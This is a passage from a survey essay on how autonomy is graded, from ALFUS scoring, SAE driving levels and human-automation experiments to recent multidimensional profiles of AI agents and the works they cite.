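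To score a system, evaluators break its mission into smaller and smaller subtasks. They score the smallest ones on every measure that applies, often from 0 to 10, and then average the scores upwards until they have one for each axis. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with part of a reconnaissance mission, moving to a safe distance from the target area. It scores 6 on one measure and 8 on another, with weights of 1 and 1.2:

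(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The published formula divides by the number of scores instead of the sum of the weights, so it is not quite a weighted average. Dividing by that sum, 2.2, would give about 7.1. As published, the formula would combine two scores of 10 into 11 with these weights. Huang and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the weights should add up to a fixed number, and recommend using only weights of 0 and 1 until there are proper guidelines.

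An average can also hide a weakness that keeps a robot from using its other abilities. For example, a robot that is good at tactics but can barely perceive its surroundings cannot use those tactics. In such cases, Huang and colleagues suggest taking the lower of the two scores.

Environmental complexity is the hardest axis to quantify. One proposal is to divide the number of moves available to the robot by the number that would serve its mission. In an open field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If a robot in a ruined building can go in eight directions and only two lead anywhere useful, the ratio is 4, and if none do, it is infinite. But the ratio is also 1 on a narrow bridge, where the only way forward is the right one, so Huang and colleagues add a separate grade for difficulty. They grade a bridge only 5% wider than the robot, for example, as "highly restrictive".

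### A ground robot on the three axes

Consider an invented robot that spends an hour searching a partly collapsed office building for survivors. The operator tells it which building to search. It plans its own route and asks for help when it gets stuck, which takes up 12 minutes of the operator's time, or 20% of the mission. Huang and colleagues provide a table with descriptions of several levels on each axis, which gives approximate scores:

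- Mission complexity is about 4. The robot works alone, does a limited amount of planning as it goes and needs a moderately detailed understanding of its situation.
- Environmental complexity is about 7. Few routes are passable, dust makes it hard to see, and more of the building could fall.
- Human independence is about 7. The description at that level has people setting strategic goals and interacting with the robot for 6% to 35% of the time.

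The table below compares it with the same robot under remote control and with the washing machine, judging the washing machine's independence only by how much attention it needs:

| Machine | Mission | Environment | Human independence | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search robot | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Search robot, remotely controlled | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Washing machine | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |

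Ranking by human independence alone would put the washing machine above the search robot. The mean orders them more sensibly, but it gives nearly the same score to the washing machine and the remotely controlled robot, which have almost nothing in common. Participants in the ALFUS workshops considered combining the axes into a single index like this and generally thought it would be over-simplified. But Huang and colleagues left open whether a total might help designers compare trade-offs, such as giving up some independence to handle a harder mission.

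The axes are scored separately, but they are not independent. A mission to find survivors is difficult partly because of the rubble, so the same obstacle can raise two scores. An ALFUS briefing by NIST even listed independence from the communication link with the operator as a measure of environmental difficulty. Workshop participants also could not agree on whether a mission becomes less complex when a person does part of it. The table above is based on the assumption that it doesn't.

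A related question was whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous robot. Both could score 10 for human independence but have very different scores for mission and environment. Huang and colleagues concluded that the independence score means little without its context, so the group renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

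In this framework, Sheridan's levels are only a candidate for one of several measures of human independence. Scoring a mission in such detail requires a good understanding of how the system works, which an outsider may not have. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) looks for a measure based on what people can see a system do. The argument is partly about safety, because people who don't recognise in time what a system can do on its own are less able to work with it or stop it.

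### Driving levels and where they apply

The best-known scale today is the one for cars. SAE International, an engineering society, first issued its standard J3016 in 2014, and revised it in 2016, 2018 and 2021. It has six levels:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who deals with a failure? | Where does it work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
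| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The biggest change is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 system can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At level 3 the driver can stop watching, but must take over when the system signals. A level 4 system must bring the car to a reasonably safe stop by itself if something goes wrong.

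The last column refers to the operational design domain, the standard's term for the conditions in which the designer intends the system to work, such as types of road, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. The level alone gives rather little information about what a car can do. A shuttle that drives itself around one university campus in dry weather is at level 4, and so is a taxi that can handle a whole city at night and in the rain. A level 3 system for motorways across a continent might cope with far more situations than the shuttle, yet it ranks lower because it relies on a driver for help. In ALFUS terms, the levels mostly measure human independence, and the operational design domain describes the context.

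SAE assigns a level to the driving feature in use, so one car can be at level 3 on the motorway and level 0 in a side street. The standard covers only features that drive continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with no other driving feature is at level 0, even though emergency braking scored high in all four columns of the earlier table.

Drone engineers have adopted a similar approach. The levels on RoboticLab's teaching page *Autonomy levels* also specify whether a drone flies itself only under given conditions and whether a person must be ready as a fallback. One reason it gives for having levels is that different regulations may apply to systems at different levels.

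### Robots that work with people

A car's driver is sitting inside it, but people also share a task with robots that move around beside them or in another room. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, graded these robots by who senses, who plans and who acts, the same three steps that divided up robot controllers before Brooks. They have ten levels, from manual work to full autonomy. Here is how some of them would apply to a robot that fetches medicine for someone at home:

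- Teleoperation: the person steers the robot to the cabinet, using its camera.
- Batch processing: the person plans the trip, and the robot carries it out.
- Decision support: both suggest routes, the person picks one, and the robot follows it.
- Shared control with robot initiative: the robot does the whole job, but asks for help if it finds a closed door.
- Executive control: the person asks for the medicine, and the robot works out the rest.
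- Full autonomy: the robot senses, plans and acts without anyone's intervention.

In both decision support and shared control, the person and the robot both sense and plan, and the robot acts. The two differ in who makes the final choice of plan and who asks whom for help. A robot that can ask for help is more useful to someone who can't watch it constantly. Beer and colleagues advise designers to consider the task first, including how much harm a mistake would do, and then decide how much of it the robot should perform. A designer following that advice might let the medicine robot drive itself to the cabinet but leave the choice of bottle to a person.

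### Routine work and failures

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*, tested how ten levels of automation affect the operator. Thirty participants dealt with moving targets in a computer simulation. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the display, generated options, selected one and implemented it. Sometimes the automation failed, and the participants had to continue by hand.

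Performance improved most when the computer implemented the chosen option, but only as long as the automation worked. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been implementing the options themselves. Letting the computer select the option reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but made little difference to performance.

The most surprising result was that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, perhaps because people spent time comparing the computer's ideas with their own. Performance at an intermediate level therefore does not always fall between that of the levels on either side.

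Thirty people and one simulation are not much to go on, so Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked the automation in each experiment using the four-function model. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a function, or if it took on a later function, such as selecting actions as well as analysing information. They then looked at how the results changed with the degree of automation:

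| Measure | Effect of more automation |
| --- | --- |
| Routine performance | Clearly better |
| Workload while the automation works | Lower, but the pattern is weaker |
| Performance when the automation fails | Worse |
| Situation awareness | Worse |

The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. For the car, that is roughly the difference between showing drivers how quickly they are closing on the car in front and telling them to brake. Endsley and Kaber, however, found that situation awareness improved when the computer did the selecting, so the overall pattern does not hold in every task.

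Endsley later became chief scientist of the US Air Force and made a similar point in its *Autonomous Horizons* (2015): automation tends to lower situation awareness, and performance suffers when people are out of the loop. This is a particular concern for level 3 driving, which lets drivers stop watching the road but relies on them to take over when the system can't continue. The experiments found that people performed worst when they had to take over.

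The same trade-off is less certain among experienced professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear power plant operators, agree with Kaber that researchers should move from artificial tasks to real operating environments, where people may not behave as the models predict. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that the expected pattern did not appear when operators worked in a realistic plant simulator. Unlike most laboratory volunteers, trained crews can rely on procedures, colleagues and years of practice.

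Where the trade-off does exist, the best degree of automation depends on how often the system fails. Suppose that more automation saves one minute on every routine operation but adds 30 minutes whenever the system fails. It then saves time overall if the system fails less than once in 31 operations. Making the system more reliable may not settle the matter, because operators get less practice at handling failures as they become rarer, and each failure may then add more than 30 minutes.

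## Can a single scale of autonomy guide design?

By 2012 the US armed forces had several scales of autonomy and years of experience with drones. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which gives independent advice to the Secretary of Defense, told the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy.

### The Defense Science Board's objections

A task force of the Board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and concluded that they did designers more harm than good. It argued, much as the National Research Council had in 2005, that a vehicle can have several levels at once. The division of work also changes during a mission, for example when a pilot handles take-off and then lets the drone fly between waypoints.

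The Board was more worried about the effect on development programmes. If a roadmap makes the next level a milestone, engineers work on getting the computer to that level and may neglect the combination of person and machine that would do the job best. The Board blamed this for brittle designs that needed extra staff to compensate.

It also thought that planners had misread Sheridan, whose levels were terms for describing who is doing what at a given moment. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the belief that a system is either automated or not, and never intended their levels to guide design.

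The Board's figures for the Predator drone illustrate why it wanted to consider more than the vehicle itself. The data the drone collected required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of it reached soldiers on foot. Automatic takeoff and landing, already a proven technology, could lower 30% of the operating costs.

In place of levels, the Board proposed examining each design from three views:

- By role: what the computer does for the vehicle's operator, for the team leader who plans the mission, and for the commander who oversees it.
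- By phase: how the division of work changes between the start, the main part and the end of the mission.
- By trade-off: what the whole operation loses in return for each gain. For example, a route planner that relies on a fixed map is fast, but may keep following its plan after a bridge has closed.

This framework consists of questions and gives no score, so it can't rank two aircraft. The Board supported it with examples and its members' judgement, but did not compare programmes that used levels with those that didn't. The Board also kept part of the idea it rejected by describing autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to delegation of many functions under high-level supervision, which is a single scale without steps.

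The Pentagon adopted at least the Board's language, since *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeated the recommendation to adopt the three views. Carmakers instead used a scale of driving levels, which SAE published two years after the Board's advice.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, took up the Board's findings and listed seven beliefs that they considered false:

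1. Autonomy is one thing.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development roadmaps.
3. Autonomy is a component that one can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" are autonomous.
5. A fully autonomous machine no longer needs to collaborate with people.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human ability.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

The article is not independent support for the Board, because it quotes the Board at length and the Board had cited earlier work by David Woods, who co-wrote the article.

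Against the belief that autonomy is one thing, Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: it acts freely in situations it can't handle | People may not understand what it is doing |
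| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do much of the work | Under-reliance: people don't let it use its abilities |

NASA's early Mars rovers are their example of under-reliance. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely. Letting a car that can only follow motorway lanes drive itself through roadworks would be over-trust. The rover and the car might get the same middling score on a single scale, although they need opposite remedies. NASA could give the rover more freedom just by changing its policy, while the car needs better software or closer supervision.

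The two terms do not cover every sense of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues link self-sufficiency to Luck and colleagues' view that an autonomous agent generates its own goals. But a robot could generate goals it cannot achieve, so goal generation seems to need its own dimension.

They next argue that a machine's autonomy depends on its task and setting. A home thermostat is self-sufficient and self-directed in a living room, but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Likewise, a Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends on a team, which depends on the rest of the mission. An engineer therefore can't install autonomy as a component, because the same component might give a machine a lot of autonomy in one place and none in another.

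The last three beliefs concern what happens to people when a machine does more. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that little could be more troublesome to a busy group than a colleague who works perfectly well alone but can't coordinate with anyone. The owner of a household robot also still has a role, which is now to set the robot's goals and monitor its progress. This takes different skills from doing the housework.

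Efficient machines may not even reduce the total amount of work. Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems" holds that people use any improvement to do more work or to work faster. In an example from the Board, planners expected drones to fly 20 surveillance orbits, but demand rose to 85, around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol.

### Coactive design

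Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from interdependence rather than a scale of autonomy. By interdependence they mean the ways in which people and machines rely on one another in a shared activity. Some of it is required, as when a robot can't lift a heavy box without help. The rest is optional, such as a warning to watch one's step. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle the optional kind.

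The designer breaks the job into steps and asks two questions about each one. How well can each party do it alone? And could the other party make it possible, more reliable or faster? Johnson and colleagues used this method in a 2013 competition held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. Part of their analysis, simplified, looks like this:

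| Step | Robot alone | Operator alone | Consequence for the design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise the hose | Can't | Reliable | The operator shows the robot where it is |
| Keep balance while walking | Can | Can't, because signals take half a second | Put a lot of work into the walking software |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Let either do it, with help from the other |
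| Check the grip | Can't | Can, with a good view | Let the operator look from any angle |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, recognising the hose would be at level 1 and keeping balance at level 7 or above. An average of the two levels would describe neither task, and the designer could not learn from it that the operator needs a better view of the hand.

To help each other, the parties must each be able to see what the other is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and influence it (directability). In the team's interface, the operator marked the hose by dragging a virtual yellow one over it. If the robot lost track of its position, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one on the screen. The operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back, which happened 34 times over five runs. A virtual arm also turned red if the operator chose a position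 the real arm couldn't reach.

An attempt to automate more of the task showed why these requirements matter. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot play it back. This often failed, because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator no longer could either. They then let the operator watch the script step by step, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. During the competition's five hose runs, half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

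Rarely used controls were also important. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through the virtual arm, but three of the five runs would have failed without the option to move individual joints.

DARPA limited the data that teams could send, to encourage autonomous solutions. Johnson and colleagues' team accepted a penalty for sending more and still won, scoring 52 points out of 60, while the runner-up among the 26 teams scored 39. The win shows that the method can produce a very good system, but not how much the method contributed, since the same team might have done well with another approach.

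### The defence of levels

David Kaber, who had tested ten levels with Endsley in 1999, still defended the levels in 2018, when he opened an exchange about them in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. He conceded that experiments gave inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, he called levels "handy" and the best thing researchers had to offer designers, and cited SAE's adoption of a scale as evidence that they were useful.

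Kaber proposed adding to each level of driving automation a description of how it affects the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

Wickens preferred a coarser measure, the "degree of automation", and argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that both simplifying and elaborating it could answer some of Kaber's concerns. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues had used this measure to rank the systems in their 18 experiments. Slides hosted by NASA illustrate it with an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. Showing only the most threatening aircraft is a higher level of help than showing all of them. Suggesting "climb or turn left" moves to a later function, and telling the pilot to climb is a higher level within that function.

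Wickens called the trade-off between routine performance and failures the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Designers can use it as a simple prediction before they know many details.

Endsley also valued levels, but as one variable in a larger model. Endsley's slides in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* present the level alongside the choices of which function to automate and when.

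The main evidence for the prediction was the combined analysis of those 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four used participants other than students, and that one of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They added their own study of nuclear plant operators to these four and looked at the five studies separately. Routine performance had a strong positive correlation with the degree of automation in one study, a strong negative correlation in another, and none in the other three. In their own study, situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the overall pattern.

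Five studies can't settle the matter either. The method ranked results by statistical significance, so "no correlation" may only mean that a study was too small to detect one. When Jamieson and Skraaning later published their plant study in full, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested the prediction.

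Practitioners were also divided. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had written explicit levels into their policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, so several airlines concluded that no simple hierarchy existed and dropped the rigid definitions. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a software architect from Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

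In a later review, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) assigned the rival methods to different stages of design. Levels help at the concept stage, when a team is deciding roughly what to automate, while coactive design helps with detailed design and prototype testing. This division is sensible because a scale can help a team choose between a warning and automatic braking, but not work out what the driver needs to see.

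### Would a profile escape the same objections?

Several of these objections apply only to single scales. A profile with a score for each function can describe an aircraft whose throttle is automatic while the pilot steers. Separate scores for self-sufficiency and self-directedness would distinguish the Mars rover from the over-trusted car. A profile can also represent changes during a mission, but only if someone scores each phase separately.

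The argument about context also applies to profiles, which use several scores instead of one. Giving the thermostat five scores would not make any of them valid in Antarctica. The ALFUS framework partly addressed this problem by scoring the mission and the environment as well as the machine's independence.

Extra dimensions make prediction harder. Four functions with four degrees of automation each give 4^4 = 256 possible profiles. Endsley and Kaber tested ten levels with 30 people, so testing every profile at the same rate would take nearly 800 people for a single task. Fewer would be enough if the effects of automating each function added up, but Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that complex systems are so predictable. They warn that using several scales at once could leave researchers describing unique cases, without general predictions for designers.

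A profile of the machine would also leave out how people work with it. While planning for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and colleagues had to ask whether operators should deal with many automatic controllers separately or with one program that represents them all. They also had to decide whether one crew member should communicate with it privately or the whole crew should be able to follow the exchange. Designers could answer both questions differently for two plants with identical automation, and the plants' profiles would still be the same.

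## What do current profiles of AI agents score, and whom do they cite?

Interest in grading agents revived in 2023, as developers gave large language models tools such as web browsers and let them work through tasks in several steps. Most of the schemes that followed are profiles, which grade an agent separately on each dimension. Others are single scales of autonomy, the kind the Defense Science Board had told the Pentagon to abandon.

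### The first profiles

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to anticipate the harm such systems might do. They declined to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks, and named four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
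- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

One example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, follow up the bibliographies and write the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, which saves the user from deciding which papers are relevant but also removes their control over that decision.

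Chan and colleagues left autonomy off the list because they thought the word combined several things they wanted to separate. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but not agentic.

None of the four characteristics has ordered steps. Chan and colleagues suggest that society could set a threshold of agency and keep systems above it out of sectors such as energy, finance and criminal justice. To apply that threshold, a regulator would need a measure for each characteristic, which Chan and colleagues call for, and a rule for combining the measures, which they don't offer.

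Later that year, Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, lists their four dimensions as goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. On this view, a system is more agentic the more it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". Unlike Chan and colleagues' list, these dimensions would distinguish a robot that delivers parcels in an empty warehouse from one that does the same job in a busy hospital.

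### Dung's five dimensions

In 2024 a philosopher took up two of Chan and colleagues' characteristics. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes animals as well as machines, and distinguishes lower and higher degrees on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Lower degree | Higher degree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Ascribing goals to the system helps to predict it | It works out the expected value of each action from what the action leads to and how valuable that is |
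| Autonomy | It can start acting by itself | It also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | It acts under a person's supervision, or only in a virtual world | It acts on the physical world without help or monitoring |
| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | It makes coherent plans over long periods |

The fifth dimension, intentionality, is acting for reasons. Dung considers a system intentional if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

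A system can also fall below the lower degree. A pocket calculator has no goals in this sense, because it does not keep seeking any state. ChatGPT lacks minimal autonomy if it acts only when someone prompts it. A language model that produces only text lacks minimal efficacy, because a person has to act on what it writes. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy.

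The autonomy scale ranks learning above self-starting, so it has no level for a system that learns a great deal but acts only when prompted.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six steps

The most detailed profile comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compare seven definitions of an agent, from Russell and Norvig's to Shavit and colleagues', and draw out four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They concede that generality is not explicit in every definition. Each dimension runs from 0 to 5. Here are the steps for three of them, where the "principal" is usually the person or group directing the system:

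| Step | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal | Can perform no task |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters related tasks, such as board games |
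| 3 | Performs most tasks; needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several different domains |
| 4 | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and orders many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Works in most domains of human thinking |
| 5 | Performs all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague objectives | Performs every human cognitive task |

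Efficacy combines how much the system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is:

| Impact | Simulated environment | Reached through people | Physical environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If we number the three levels of impact and the three environments from 1 to 3, every score below the first row is impact + environment − 1. Total control of a simulation therefore gets the same score as a slight influence on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the scores as rough guides and expect the weights to change with the application.

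Many language-model agents fit none of the three environments, which is a serious gap in a scheme for governing such agents. A program that transfers money or deletes a company's database does not act in a simulation, need a human intermediary or handle physical objects.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy steps from SAE's driving levels, and each step depends partly on how many tasks the system automates: one, a range, most or all. Counting tasks works for driving because steering, braking and watching the road are parts of one job. For AI systems in general, it is unclear what "all tasks" includes. For example, a program that reorders printer paper without asking anyone fits step 1 because it automates a single task, but it also fits step 5 because it does its whole job without oversight.

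In footnotes, they try to connect goal complexity with the theory of computation. Goals at step 1 typically belong to P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Goals at steps 3 and 4 often belong to NP, the class whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. But these classes do not separate the steps, because steps 3 and 4 share a class and every problem in P is also in NP. They also suggest measuring how long people would need for the tasks that a system can reliably complete, which seems more practical.

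They score four systems. The two language models are long out of date, but they show how the scheme works:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, text only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

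Only three of the six possible pairs have a clear order. On every dimension, Claude scores at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and Waymo scores at least as high as AlphaGo. Waymo and Claude can't be ranked against each other because Waymo is more independent and has more physical impact, while Claude works in more domains.

Some scores are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, the level for breaking goals into subgoals, but add that it lacked the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex goals.

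Each dimension is meant to inform a different safeguard. Periodic review may be enough for a system at autonomy step 1, while one at step 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Efficacy indicates how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects whether a tester can simply compare outputs with instructions, and generality affects whether the rules should cover one sector or many. A developer who adds tools or memory can change the profile without changing the underlying model, so the paper recommends reassessing each deployment regularly.

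### Bent's requirements and a compendium of measures

Bent complained that researchers used "agent" for systems with almost nothing in common, such as a group of language models making medical decisions and a program learning to play hide and seek. Bent's solution begins with three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue adaptable goals through multi-step planning, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions. These requirements exclude simple chatbots and would also exclude a thermostat.

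Systems that pass then get one of three levels on each of five dimensions:

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental interaction | Chooses from a fixed set of actions | Takes several kinds of input and uses basic tools | Combines actions and tools in unstructured surroundings |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Adapts simple plans in a narrow domain | Coordinates goals that affect one another | Forms abstract goals and keeps refining them |
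| Temporal coherence | Has short-term memory | Keeps context from one conversation to the next | Has layers of memory for different time spans |
| Learning and adaptation | Updates its settings in separate training sessions | Learns while working | Combines knowledge across domains and learns how to learn |
| Autonomy | Meets known errors with preset responses | Diagnoses errors and selects a response | Works out responses to new kinds of error |

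A standard robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold level for environmental interaction and goals, and at the intermediate level for temporal coherence and autonomy. It cannot improve with experience, so it seems to fall below the lowest level of learning. Bent still treats it as an agent, yet excludes traditional expert systems partly because they do not learn. Learning is not one of the three requirements, so a lack of it should not count against either the vacuum cleaner or expert systems.

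Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, keep the five dimensions and collect measures for them from recent research. One measure of autonomy is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in, and another is the number of interventions per step. Suppose an agent does ten tasks of 20 steps each, and its supervisor steps in once during two of them and four times during another. The first measure is 3/10, or 0.3, and the second is 6/200, or 0.03. Low figures suggest autonomy only if the supervisor is paying attention.

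Another measure, "adaptability delta", is the gain in performance after an agent has seen a few examples. An agent that improves from 40% to 70% scores 30 points, and one that improves from 95% to 97% scores 2. The measure therefore penalises an agent that already does well on a new task.

The measures for temporal coherence are less settled. Genesereth and Nilsson called an agent hysteretic if its response depended on an internal state. The compendium includes a hysteresis index from a 2026 paper by McCants, who uses the word to mean resistance to drifting from an established meaning. The index is the average distance between the internal states that the same test input produces at two different times. A stable system should score near zero, but Lassiter and Bent list a low score as a sign of instability, so either the formula or its interpretation must be backwards.

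The compendium also contains another profile, Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, which draws on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. It scores purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence from 0 to 4. Volition, for example, has these steps:

- 0: acts only when prompted
- 1: fills small gaps in its instructions
- 2: starts simple subplans or asks for clarification
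- 3: launches multi-step plans independently
- 4: sustains self-directed activity across different contexts

The other four scales are similar. Purpose runs from purely reactive behaviour to goals that persist across contexts, and foresight from no anticipation to reliable comparison of several possible futures. Temporal commitment runs from abandoning tasks immediately to persisting under hostile interference, and coherence from contradictory reasoning to consistency across contexts.

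Lassiter and Bent also point out remaining gaps. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never define the "mastery" of tasks that their generality scale depends on.

### Scales of autonomy alone

Two widely discussed scales describe roles. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, grade the AI's role, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the user's:

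| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI is a … | Feng and colleagues: the user is an … or a … |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tool: automates minor steps | Operator: plans the work, and the agent acts on request |
| 2 | Consultant: plays a substantial part when asked | Collaborator: works alongside an agent that can handle multi-step tasks |
| 3 | Collaborator: coordinates with a person as an equal | Consultant: advises an agent that leads the planning |
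| 4 | Expert: leads, with human feedback | Approver: helps only when the agent gets stuck |
| 5 | Agent: works fully autonomously | Observer: can read the log but not intervene |

"Consultant" and "collaborator" appear in both columns at different levels because the labels describe the machine's role in one scale and the person's role in the other. Morris and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for their top level, which would exclude nearly everything researchers now call an agent.

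They pair their autonomy levels with a separate performance scale. It starts at "emerging", roughly equal to an unskilled person, then rises through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to better than everyone. They apply it separately to narrow and general systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted more than two degrees of generality, so their own generality scale has six steps.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer could require a very capable agent to wait for approval before every action, and a scale based on capability would not reflect that restriction.

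On the OECD's simpler four-level scale, a system only makes recommendations, acts only if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without human involvement. Reuth Mirsky's 2025 scale has six levels, L0 to L5, the same number as SAE's.

These scales can give different results even for a simple case. An assistant that plans a whole trip by itself but asks its user to approve each payment is at the second of the OECD's four levels and at about step 3 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale. Its place on Feng and colleagues' scale is unclear, because leading the planning fits level 3 but waiting for approval fits level 1. Level 4 is named "approver", but it does not fit because an agent at that level contacts the user only when it cannot continue.

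### Which older works do they cite?

The bibliographies of four of these works show a clear pattern:

| Work | Russell and Norvig | Wooldridge and Jennings | Franklin and Graesser | Castelfranchi and Falcone | Sheridan and successors | ALFUS | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues | For rational agents and autonomy | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | For a definition | No, but Wooldridge's 1999 chapter | For a definition and history | No | No, but a 2016 review of levels of automation | No | As the basis of their autonomy scale |
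| Bent | As a basis for the requirements | For weak and strong agency | In a list of 1990s work | No | No | No | No |
| Lassiter and Bent | No | For deliberative, reactive and hybrid designs | No | No | No | No | As the source of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale |

Dung cites Russell and Norvig for the higher degree of autonomy.

None of the four works in the table cites Castelfranchi and Falcone or ALFUS, and none cites Sheridan directly. These omissions are most surprising in the work of Chan and colleagues, who describe AI systems as agents to which people delegate tasks without saying how to do them. They take this idea from principal–agent theory in economics, which studies how one party gets another, with different information and incentives, to act for it.

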